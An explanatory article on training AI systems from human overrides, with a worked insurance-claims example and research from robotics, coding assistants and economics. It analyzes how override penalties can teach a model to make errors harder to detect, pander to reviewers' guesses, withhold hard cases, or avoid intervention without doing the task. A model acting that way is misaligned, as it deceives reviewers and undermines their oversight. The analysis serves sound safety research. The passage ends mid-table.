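# How training on human overrides can teach models to avoid correction

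## How human overrides become training data

An override is a person's rejection, edit, reversal or interruption of something an AI system proposed or did, as when a programmer dismisses a suggested line of code or a clerk reverses a drafted decision. Companies record overrides, and some use the records to train the next version of the same system, because they cost little to collect and often identify real mistakes. This also ties training to the number of objections people raise, which a model can lower by being right more often or by avoiding objections in other ways.

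Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to read claims and draft decisions. A household asks for $1,840 to replace a kitchen floor after a leak. The assistant drafts a denial, reasoning that the water seeped in gradually, which the contract excludes. A clerk opens the file, notices a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe, changes the denial to payment in full and moves on to the next claim. The clerk is the reviewer, a term that covers anyone who can accept or override an output, whether a paid checker, a professional or an ordinary user.

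The software then adds a row to the override log, which records the model's outputs and what reviewers did with them. The row holds the claim file, the draft, the clerk's version and, if the screen has a box for it and the clerk filled it in, a reason. Later, engineers collect the rows, discard the ones they distrust and turn the rest into training examples. Training adjusts the model's policy, the learned rule it uses to choose outputs. If the new version does well in tests, the clerks start using it, and the log records its drafts and what the clerks do with them.

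Much of the method for turning overrides into training data comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a score, called the reward, based on human judgments or on a model of those judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes the standard pipeline, in which people first compare tens of thousands of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and that model then supplies the reward. An override log can replace these comparisons. It can also be used without putting the data in comparison form, because one row of the log can become several quite different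 training examples.

### One record, three uses

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) works out the mathematics for this kind of row, which it writes as a triple $(x, y, y')$. The context is $x$ (the claim file), the model's output is $y$ (the denial), and the user's final version is $y'$ (the payment). When the user changes nothing, $y' = y$.

The simplest way to use an override is imitation. Training raises the probability of the clerk's version $y'$ given the file $x$ by maximizing the average of $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. The example shows the model in full what to do instead, but the data leaves out the denial, so nothing marks it as the mistake to avoid. GitHub ran into this limit with the model behind its Copilot edit suggestions. Imitation could teach the model what a good suggestion looks like, but could not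 explicitly teach it what makes a suggestion bad.

Imitating corrections has a longer history in robotics, where the best-known method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a defect in plain copying. A driving model trained on an expert's recordings sees only the situations the expert gets into. If a mistake takes it to the edge of the road, it has no examples to follow there and makes more mistakes. If the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, the number of extra mistakes over a task of $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger runs the current model, asks the expert what to do in every situation the model reached, adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains and repeats. The number of extra mistakes then grows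 in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover quickly from the model's mistakes. At a 1 percent error rate over 100 steps, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, while the second allows about one in total, plus a constant, if the 1 percent rate holds in the situations the model itself reaches.

An override log shares DAgger's main advantage, which is that the corrections concern what the model actually did. Compounding errors hardly matter for a one-step decision like the claim, but they matter a lot for an agent that takes fifty actions in a row. However, a DAgger expert labels every situation, while a clerk gives an answer only when overriding the model. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls exhaustive labeling unnatural in time-sensitive work such as driving, and describes a more convenient variant, HG-DAgger, in which the expert watches and takes over only when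 the policy misbehaves. Override logs are similar, in that they contain no expert answer to learn from when the person didn't step in.

Both variants also assume the expert is right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for fully trusting its teacher, since teachers make mistakes. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train robots partly on takeovers by human operators. They label every human correction as a good action, regardless of their own estimate of its value. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but concede that taking over is disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

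Recent work applies DAgger to language-model agents, mostly with a stronger model as the expert. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports consistent gains on software-engineering tasks from a teacher model that steps in during the student's attempts. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the expert model takes over at random turns. These results support the training method but tell us little about human override logs. People step in for a reason, so the timing of their overrides carries information that random takeovers lack.

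A second use of the row keeps both versions and treats them as a preference pair: the reviewer liked $y'$ better than $y$. A common algorithm for such pairs, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), maximizes the average of

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the new model to the old one. In words, payment should gain probability relative to denial. The pair keeps the direction of the change and drops the assumption that the clerk's version is right. That helps when reviewers fix only part of what is wrong, say the amount, and leave a clumsy letter as it stands. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) builds similar pairs without any human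 objection, by setting an expert's action against the action the student model would probably have taken.

A comparison pair needs both the system's output and the human's alternative, but some overrides leave only one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes corrections, which people make afterwards, from interventions, which they make while the system is acting. A correction leaves the original output available for comparison, whereas after an intervention one can only estimate what the system would have gone on to do.

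The third use ignores the content of the correction and penalizes the override itself. Luo and colleagues give a robot a reward of −1 for the step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. If the claims desk gave −1 for each override and 0 for each acceptance, the average reward would be minus the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override. The model can learn from the penalty that somebody objected to the denial, but not that payment was the right answer. It has to find by trial and error which other outputs escape the penalty. These might include payment, but also a smaller offer, a request for more documents, or the same denial in better prose.

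The penalty is crude, but it takes less work from the reviewer because, as Luo and colleagues point out, detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. It is also sometimes the only option. A programmer who presses Escape to dismiss a suggestion leaves no replacement text to imitate or to pair with the rejected suggestion.

Misra and colleagues study a graded version, in which the penalty is the edit distance, roughly the number of word fragments the user changed. This recovers some detail, but it measures the amount of editing rather than the importance of the change. Changing "deny" to "pay" takes one word, while softening the tone of the covering letter might take fifty and would therefore be penalized more heavily.

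The three uses also differ in how they treat rows the reviewer left unchanged. Suppose the clerk had missed the plumber's invoice and let the denial through. The denial would then be a hidden error, meaning a wrong output that the reviewer accepted. Imitation would train the model to copy the denial. In a preference pair, the two sides would be identical, so the terms would cancel and the row would have no effect. Under the penalty, the denial would get the best possible score.

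Misra and colleagues compared imitation and preference pairs on summarization and email writing, with a language model playing the user. A "strong" user edited a draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences, while a "weak" user picked some and ignored the rest. They measured how much editing the trained models' outputs still needed, relative to length. On summaries with strong users, imitation cut the figure from 0.95 to 0.54, while preference pairs raised it to 1.08. With weak users, pairs did better, at 0.83 against 0.93 for imitation. Their theory predicts this, since copying a half-finished correction teaches a half-finished answer, but the gap lies within the spread of three runs and vanished when another model played the user at test time. On emails, pairs did better with both kinds of user. Adding the two objectives together gave the best summaries by a wide margin.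 The experiments left out reinforcement learning on the amount of editing because it was difficult to implement, so they did not test the use of overrides that resembles a penalty. They also did not test the effect of time pressure, since a simulated user has no queue of claims waiting.

### How a log differs from paid annotation

In ordinary RLHF, a company hires people to compare answers and checks their work. An override log instead records changes people made while doing their own work. Misra and colleagues see this as an advantage because users edit to get a result they need, so the edits should be of reasonable quality. Dong, who works on code completion, adds that a hired annotator might need a whole day to understand enough of a large codebase to label one example. The programmer using the tool already understands the codebase, just as the clerk already knows the claims.

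However, the log covers only what the system displayed, which leaves gaps that paid annotation can avoid. An annotator can compare two drafts sampled from the same model, but the clerk saw one denial and no alternatives. Many outputs never reach a reviewer, so a log of accepts and rejects cannot show whether they were good. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found a filter inside GitHub Copilot that scored the context of each suggestion and showed nothing when the score fell below 15 percent.

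A draft that the clerk leaves unchanged also counts as approved. The clerk may have checked it and agreed, or may not have paid attention, and the log records both cases the same way. Annotators who must pick one of two answers can be careless too, but they have to give an answer, and the company can include test questions to catch carelessness.

The reviewer's judgment also depends on the output under review and on how much work it takes to object. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested readings of greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the experimenters controlled which ones were wrong. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they flagged an error engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Those who favored automation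 relied on the suggestions too much, while skeptics caught errors more reliably. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were online crowdworkers on a short labeling task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals with caseloads. The direction of the effect still presents a problem for anyone designing a log, because a screen that requires a full correction collects the most informative data, usable for both imitation and preference pairs, but may also discourage people from objecting.

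### Who trains on these signals

The best public documentation comes from coding assistants, especially from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues explained that Cursor trains its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, by rewarding suggestions that users accept and penalizing those they reject. They called the approach unusual and wrote that most other language model providers use static datasets or paid labelers. Cursor has since extended the method to its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to train an updated model, which can ship as often as every five hours.

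Other coding companies disclose less or use different methods. Dong's employer, Augment Code, reported in 2024 that it had trained a reward model on developers' ordinary behavior, using internal data and contributions from users who opted in. Cognition used reinforcement learning for *Windsurf Tab v2*, its autocomplete model, and tested versions on users, but has not published the reward. In November 2025, GitHub described training its edit-suggestion model on recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, then on scores from an AI grader. Acceptance rates helped it choose which version to release, but it did not describe them as a reward. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub may also train on outputs that individual Copilot users "accepted or modified" and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise plans are exempt. In announcing this change, GitHub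 did not say whether it would use these records as text to imitate, as pairs or as rewards. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a method for learning from accepts and rejects, but uses an AI judge to score the completions because RLinf did not have enough real users.

For chatbots, OpenAI has confirmed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is weaker than an override because it doesn't change the answer, but it comes from the same sort of unpaid reviewer. Users also object in follow-up messages, where they complain or ask for something different, and conversation logs record these. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two collections of real conversations for such messages. Training on the content of these messages, and not just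 on the fact that users were displeased, improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Physical Intelligence's robots learn from actual interruptions by trained operators, who watch some of the runs so they can step in. In medicine, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training on clinicians' overrides, which they say earlier research had measured or tried to suppress. None of these developers describes an insurer's claims desk. It is a fair guess that some office assistants already learn from their overrides, because the methods are public and claims software has to store the decisions anyway, but the nearest documented case is a programmer accepting or rejecting a few lines of code.

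## What a model gains when overrides count against it

Suppose the insurer uses its log only to penalize overrides. Training then pushes the override rate down, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out how the model could lower it. The formula and numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

Let $e$ be the error rate, the share of drafts that are wrong by an independent standard. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that clerks override, and $f$ the false override rate, the share of correct drafts that clerks override anyway. Every override falls on either a wrong draft or a correct one, so

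$$\text{override rate} = e\,d + (1-e)\,f.$$

With $e$ at 10 percent, $d$ at 60 percent and $f$ at 5 percent, 1,000 drafts contain 100 wrong ones, and clerks override 60 of those. They also override 45 of the 900 correct drafts. That makes 105 overrides, a rate of 10.5 percent, and leaves 40 hidden errors. The rate can fall in four ways:

| Change | Override rate | Hidden errors, as a share of drafts |
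|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 4% |
| Half as many errors | 7.75% | 2% |
| Half the detection | 7.5% | 7% |
| Half the false overrides | 8.25% | 4% |
| No draft for the 200 hardest claims | 7.75% | 2% |

A model trained only on the override penalty would score slightly better by halving the chance that reviewers notice its errors than by halving the number of errors. But this would send out more than three times as many wrong decisions by post as halving the errors would.

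Cutting false overrides is often a real improvement. A clerk may reverse a correct denial because the draft gives no reason for it. If the draft cites the photograph of old water stains and the clause that excludes gradual leaks, the clerk can check both and has less cause to object. However, orderly, confident prose may also make a wrong denial more convincing. If it halves both $d$ and $f$, hidden errors rise to 7 percent, but the override rate drops to 5.25 percent, which would be the lowest in the log so far.

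The last row of the table assumes that the 200 hardest claims hold 60 of the 100 errors and that the assistant leaves them to the clerks. The other 800 drafts then have an error rate of 5 percent, so their log looks the same as that of a model that has halved its errors. Leaving hard cases to people can be sensible, but the clerks still have to decide those 200 claims. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) estimates the size of this effect for GitHub Copilot, using 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers. A filter that predicted rejections could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, 95 percent of which the programmers would have rejected, and would have raised the acceptance rate by 7.2 percent without improving any suggestion. The paper also finds that using acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestion to display can favor partial completions over complete pieces of code.

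### How much being right is worth

The formula can also be written as $f + e(d - f)$. Correcting a wrong draft lowers its chance of an override from $d$ to $f$, so the reward for being right is proportional to the gap between them. In the example, the gap is 55 percentage points, but it falls to 25 once detection has halved. A model that has learned to hide errors therefore also has less to gain from fixing them, and this matters more when training repeats. If $d$ equals $f$, clerks object to right and wrong drafts equally often, and the model gets no reward for accuracy. If $d$ falls below $f$, the model is rewarded more for wrong drafts than for correct ones.

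Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same quantity for reinforcement learning with an unreliable grader. They analyze GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If acceptance is the reward, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes over training as

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{d-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

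where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the scores. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of $d - f$ decides whether errors die out or take over. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small language model on Python tasks while corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. The corruption was synthetic, so the experiment supports the account of training but has nothing to tell about how large the gap is for human reviewers.

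The model can learn to escape overrides without intending to or having any concept of the clerk who reviews its letters. The equation belongs to a family that biologists use for natural selection, in which types that do better than average become more common. When a clerk lets a smoothly written but wrong denial through, the update makes that denial more likely, just as it would a correct payment. In this analysis, training cannot strengthen an answer the model never produces, so the model must first produce an answer that escapes overrides by chance. That may not be much of an obstacle for a system that drafts thousands of letters a day.

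The result also assumes that clerks are equally likely to catch every kind of error, which they aren't. Suppose two-thirds of the errors concern amounts, and clerks catch 90 percent of those, while the rest involve an exclusion at the back of the contract, and clerks catch none of them. Clerks still catch 60 percent of all errors. But when a claim depends on the exclusion, they always accept a wrong draft and override a correct one 5 percent of the time, so the penalty favors the wrong draft. Training can therefore make the model worse on some kinds of claims even when clerks catch most errors overall.

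Some human reviewers have almost no gap between $d$ and $f$. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than random. Random overrides fall on right and wrong recommendations at about the same rate, so $d$ is close to $f$. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study did not train a model on these overrides, but a developer who pooled them all would mix a few informative records with many that carry little information about accuracy.

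### What makes a reviewer object

So far $d$ and $f$ have been fixed numbers, but they come from decisions people make. A reasonable first guess is that people override when they expect the gain to exceed the effort. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model people supervising a robot this way. Their example is a robot arm moving fast toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter. The person takes over because they expect the arm to break the jar. If the jar were plastic, they might let the arm continue, since less would be at stake.

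In the model, the probability that the person steps in is

$$\Phi\!\left(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\right).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action $a$ that the person would take in situation $s$. The second term is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, based on their mental picture of it, $\hat\pi$. The effort of stepping in is $c$. The cumulative normal curve $\Phi$, which makes this a probit model, turns the result into a probability. If the expected gain equals the effort, the person steps in half the time. One more unit of effort lowers that to about 16 percent.

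The formula doesn't include the robot's actual next action, because the person has to decide whether to intervene before seeing it. Interventions can therefore become less frequent without any change in the robot's behavior, either because people come to expect better of it or because taking over becomes more trouble. A claims clerk does see the assistant's draft before deciding, but usually can't tell whether it is right without opening the file. The clerk's opinion of the assistant probably affects whether they open the file, much as people's expectations of the robot affect whether they take over.

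Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on 10 people who supervised a real robot arm fitting a block through a hole. It predicted their interventions better than a neural network did, or than always guessing that nobody would step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık list two weaknesses. The model assumes that people know accurately what the robot can do, and it accounts for only the current moment.

The second weakness looks serious. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's immediate action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. The interventions differed in that they came after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backward over the preceding steps. People's corrections were also often poor, and worse than the demonstrations people gave of the whole task. Penalizing a robot for interventions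 like these would mostly penalize lack of progress. That is often fair, but a robot that moves steadily toward a bad result might draw fewer interventions than one that pauses on the way to a good one.

In ordinary office software, much of what determines an override is unrelated to the output. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions came from developers and projects with much higher past acceptance rates than rejected ones did. Timing also matters. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) reports that programmers often accept a suggestion before thinking about it, which inflates acceptance rates, and recommends measuring how much accepted code remains in the codebase after a certain time. Without that measurement, a suggestion stays in the log as a success even if the programmer finds a mistake in it ten minutes later.

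Wikipedia has had to distinguish edits that people will undo from edits that are wrong. Its volunteers revert one another's edits all the time. Wikimedia's *ORES*, a service that scores edits so that volunteers know which to look at first, offered a model called "reverted", which predicted whether somebody would eventually undo an edit. It was easy to set up because the history of reverts supplied the training data. But Wikimedia warned that people revert many edits for reasons other than damage or vandalism. A separate model called "damaging" predicted harm, and a third, "goodfaith", predicted whether the editor meant well. Volunteers had to label edits by hand to train both.

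Wikimedia preferred the labels that took more work to collect where it could get them. Its *Status Update (May 2, 2018)* (2018) includes a notice from October 2017 that it had cleaned up the old "reverted" models wherever better support was available. It later began predicting reverts again. ERCIM's help page *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* describes the older predictions of damage and a 2024 model that works in any language and predicts how likely an edit is to need reverting. Reverts are about as close to an override log as public data gets. The main difference is that these models only sort edits. An AI that wrote the edits and lost points for every revert would learn to avoid whatever Wikipedians tend to undo, including good edits that they undo for other reasons.

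### The economics of "yes men"

Economists have studied a similar problem in human employees. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that when a firm relies on a supervisor's subjective judgment to evaluate a worker, the worker has an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. This incentive arises because the firm needs to motivate the worker to put in effort.

*Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss wants to know a number $X$ and has a rough estimate, $B$. An employee can work to get a better estimate, $S$. If nobody will ever learn the true $X$, the boss can reward effort only by paying more when $S$ is close to $B$. This works as long as the employee knows nothing about $B$, because the best way to get close to $B$ is then to estimate $X$ well. Once the employee can find out what the boss thinks, the employee has an incentive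 to put effort into that instead.

At the claims desk, $X$ is the correct payment and $B$ is the clerk's impression after a quick look at the file. Suppose the correct payment is $1,840, but the file contains a note in which the clerk guessed $1,200. If training rewards drafts that the clerk accepts, a draft for $1,200 may well score better than the correct one. The assistant already has the clerk's guess, because the note is part of its input.

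Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. By their argument, the problem with override logs comes from how the company sets the reward, not from human review itself. An insurer, unlike the boss in the basic model, can also learn the right answer for some claims later, from appeals or from audits (independent checks of a sample of outputs).

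Nyman and Cummins found that competition between workers doesn't reliably prevent yes men. When a firm ranks employees against one another, their decisions can still agree too much with preconceived notions. Individual contracts reduced the problem. An adviser can also pander when their preferences are close to the client's. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who shares the client's preferences about which project to choose, but doesn't take account of what the client would gain by rejecting them all. The adviser steers toward projects that look better, even when another would be better for both. A clerk who can throw out any draft is in much the same position as that client.

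In Prendergast's model, agreement earns money, but *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that something similar can happen when it doesn't. In the paper's model, a company wants its AI assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as the company advertises, and the user sometimes checks an answer against the truth. If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate how far the answers depart from what the user already believed, because a source with better evidence would depart further. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy pulls some answers toward the user's belief. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling people what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

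Cheng and Reshidi prove these results mathematically and do not test them on users, and the company in their model chooses its policy knowing how people check. The uneven scrutiny carries over to override logs. If clerks look hard only at drafts that surprise them, they are least likely to catch errors that match what they already thought, and a penalty on overrides will leave those errors in place.

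### When fewer overrides do mean better outputs

There is also a good case that penalizing overrides rewards accuracy when reviewers catch most errors and seldom object to correct work. The override rate is then close to the error rate, and lowering one lowers the other. Careful clerks might have $d$ at 95 percent and $f$ at 1 percent. At the same 10 percent error rate, 91 percent of their overrides correct real mistakes, compared with 57 percent in the first example. Halving the errors cuts the override rate from 10.4 to 5.7 percent. To gain as much by hiding errors, the model would have to get about half of its mistakes past people who now catch nearly all of them, which is likely to be harder than reading the plumber's invoice correctly.

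A model also gains less from hiding errors as it improves. With an error rate of 1 percent and $d$ at 60 percent, even eliminating detection would lower the override rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Reviewers don't have to be excellent for training to work. Rad and colleagues predict that any positive gap between $d$ and $f$ leads to the same final accuracy, and that a smaller gap only slows training.

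Experiments offer some support. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model on short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results used as its reward. The model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean rewards when 20 percent of the results were reversed, and within about 2 points when 30 percent were, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent. Reversing 20 percent of results leaves a gap of 60 points between $d$ and $f$, and reversing 30 percent leaves 40 points. The claims desk in the first example has a gap of 55 points, which is within the range where training still worked well.

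That comparison needs care for two reasons. The small losses came from reversing the results for a whole batch of answers at once. Reversing them for single answers, which is closer to what a careless clerk does, seemed to cause larger losses, though Plesner and colleagues had only one or two runs for most of these settings. More importantly, they drew the errors afresh each time, so no particular kind of wrong answer reliably passed, and they note that their controlled tests do not model persistent blind spots. When another language model judged the answers instead, the best score was 0.871 with a larger judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, against 0.900 with real tests. Those were single runs, and the judges differed in more than size, but the errors of a tired clerk who always skips the back of the contract are probably more like a weak judge's than like random errors.

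The best field evidence comes from *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of warehouse packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to fill it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In other cases they couldn't or didn't want to follow a complicated packing plan exactly.

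Sun and colleagues used machine learning on a company's record of overrides to predict when workers would override packing instructions by switching to a larger box, and then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, this reduced switching on the targeted packages from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and cut their average packing time by 4.5 percent.

This is the evidence for the optimistic view that comes closest to a real override log. It still differs from the training described above, because the researchers chose how the algorithm would respond to a likely override instead of using a reward that let it find its own way of avoiding one. The change was also a concession to the workers, since the original algorithm had aimed to fill boxes as tightly as possible. Whether a larger box is a better instruction depends on what Alibaba wants from its packing. The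 company could at least judge speed without relying on the override rate, because it timed the packing in both groups.

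## Avoiding intervention without doing the task

A model that has to find its own way to avoid overrides may settle on one that doesn't complete the task. Roboticists have studied this problem most directly, because a simulator lets them see exactly what a robot does to avoid being stopped.

Much of their work builds on RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues that gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. While the robot runs its current policy, a person watches and can take control at any moment, steer for a few steps and hand control back. The software stores every step and its reward, including the steps the person took. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy using everything collected so far, and the robot tries again.

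The algorithm also learns to avoid the steps that lead up to a takeover. It estimates the total future reward of each action, counting later rewards slightly less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 percent, an action that makes a takeover inevitable ten steps later is worth about −0.90. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach a car to brake at the last moment, whereas the penalty teaches it to avoid getting into that position.

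A person can therefore supply useful interventions without being good at the task. To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors who step in with probability

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi^{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta, \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action in situation $s$, $\pi^{\text{exp}}(s)$ is the action the supervisor would take, and $Q^{\text{ref}}$ represents the supervisor's judgment of how good each action is. If the supervisor judges their own action better than the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$, they intervene with probability $\beta$, which is about 0.95. The model treats the supervisor's skill and judgment separately, so a supervisor can have one without the other.

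On a simulated walking robot, the weakest supervisor scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. RLIF reached 103 with this supervisor's help, while HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, reached 12. Averaged over supervisors of different skill, RLIF scored 1.4 to 2.8 times as high as standard HG-DAgger, depending on the task. Luo and colleagues summarize their results as a two- to threefold improvement over the best variants of DAgger. They also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training over six rounds, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. After seven rounds on another task, it unfolded a cloth 95 percent of the time.

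These gains depend on people intervening when the policy is doing badly. When interventions came at random, the same weak supervisor produced a walking score of 19 instead of 103. When they came from a supervisor with very poor judgment, the score was 34. The mathematical guarantee for RLIF includes the same condition:

$$V^\star - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^\star - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^\star - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

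The left side measures how far the trained policy $\tilde\pi$ falls short of the best possible one. The first term on the right is the shortfall of the supervisor's judgment or skill, whichever is better. The second term grows with $\delta$, which is how much bad behavior the supervisor tolerates at each step. $\epsilon$ measures how often the trained policy departs from what the supervisor would do, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the denominator multiplies the tolerated loss by 100, so the guarantee is weak if the supervisor tolerates much bad behavior.

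### Why many behaviors avoid intervention equally well

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out what happens when the supervisor tolerates a lot. Their supervisor has only an emergency stop button. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$, again with later steps counting less. Call this list of frequencies $d$. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor presses the button, the policy's intervention rate is

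$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The achievable lists $d$ form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners like a cube, but usually with many more dimensions. Since $\mathcal{I}$ is a weighted sum, it changes at a constant rate in any direction. It can therefore be lowest at a single corner or along an entire edge or flat side, all of which are called faces. Minimizing interventions restricts the policy to the face where $\mathcal{I}$ is lowest, but gives no reason to prefer one point on that face to another.

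Suppose the assistant at the claims desk can pay, deny or ask for more documents on a certain kind of valid claim. Its policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one choice at each corner. If clerks override only denials, the override rate is zero along the whole edge between "pay" and "ask", and an assistant that always pays scores the same as one that always asks for more documents. If clerks also override needless requests, the override rate is zero only at the "pay" corner.

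Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by how much real performance can vary on this face:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^\star \rangle.$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the set of behaviors that draw the fewest interventions, and $r^\star$ is the true reward for the task, which the robot never sees. The expression gives the largest difference in true reward between two behaviors in this set. In the triangle, if paying is worth 1 and asking is worth 0, the difference is 1 when clerks override only denials and 0 when they also override needless requests. A smaller difference means the interventions are more informative. $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ contains only one behavior if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but many if the supervisor reacts only to a single dangerous move.

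Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing one behavior from the face picks the best one for every task. The missing information about the task has to come from a source other than the interventions.

They show the practical effect with a simulated spacecraft that is supposed to settle on a landing pad. The supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. It did this in different ways in different training runs, as expected when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. In another simulation, a running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

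A model can learn to avoid intervention even without a penalty. In a further experiment, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty for a stop to zero but had the algorithm treat each stop as the permanent end of the task. The robot still learned to avoid stops, because each one cut off the reward it could otherwise have gone on to collect, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers solved this by having the algorithm treat a stop as a break in the recording, estimate how much reward the robot could still have earned from that point, and include that estimate in its calculation. The same problem could arise for an office agent that gets a reward for every task it finishes and loses the task whenever a user takes over.

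### Using an earlier policy to choose between them

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes the missing information from a policy the robot already has. In their experiments this prior policy, $\pi_0$, usually comes from copying demonstrations of the task. It knows roughly what to do but doesn't do it well. RIFT maximizes the expected value of

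$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big] \Big).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for interventions. The second penalizes departing from the prior policy, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities and $\omega$ sets the weight of that difference. In most of the lander experiments $\omega$ was only 0.001, so avoiding interventions took priority, and the prior policy mainly determined which behavior was learned when several avoided interventions equally well. The prior policy came from demonstrations of landing, so the lander trained with RIFT learned to land.

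Pronovost and colleagues also tested RIFT with late and unreliable interventions. The table shows how often the lander succeeded.

| Interventions during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or added errors | 62–66% | 99% |
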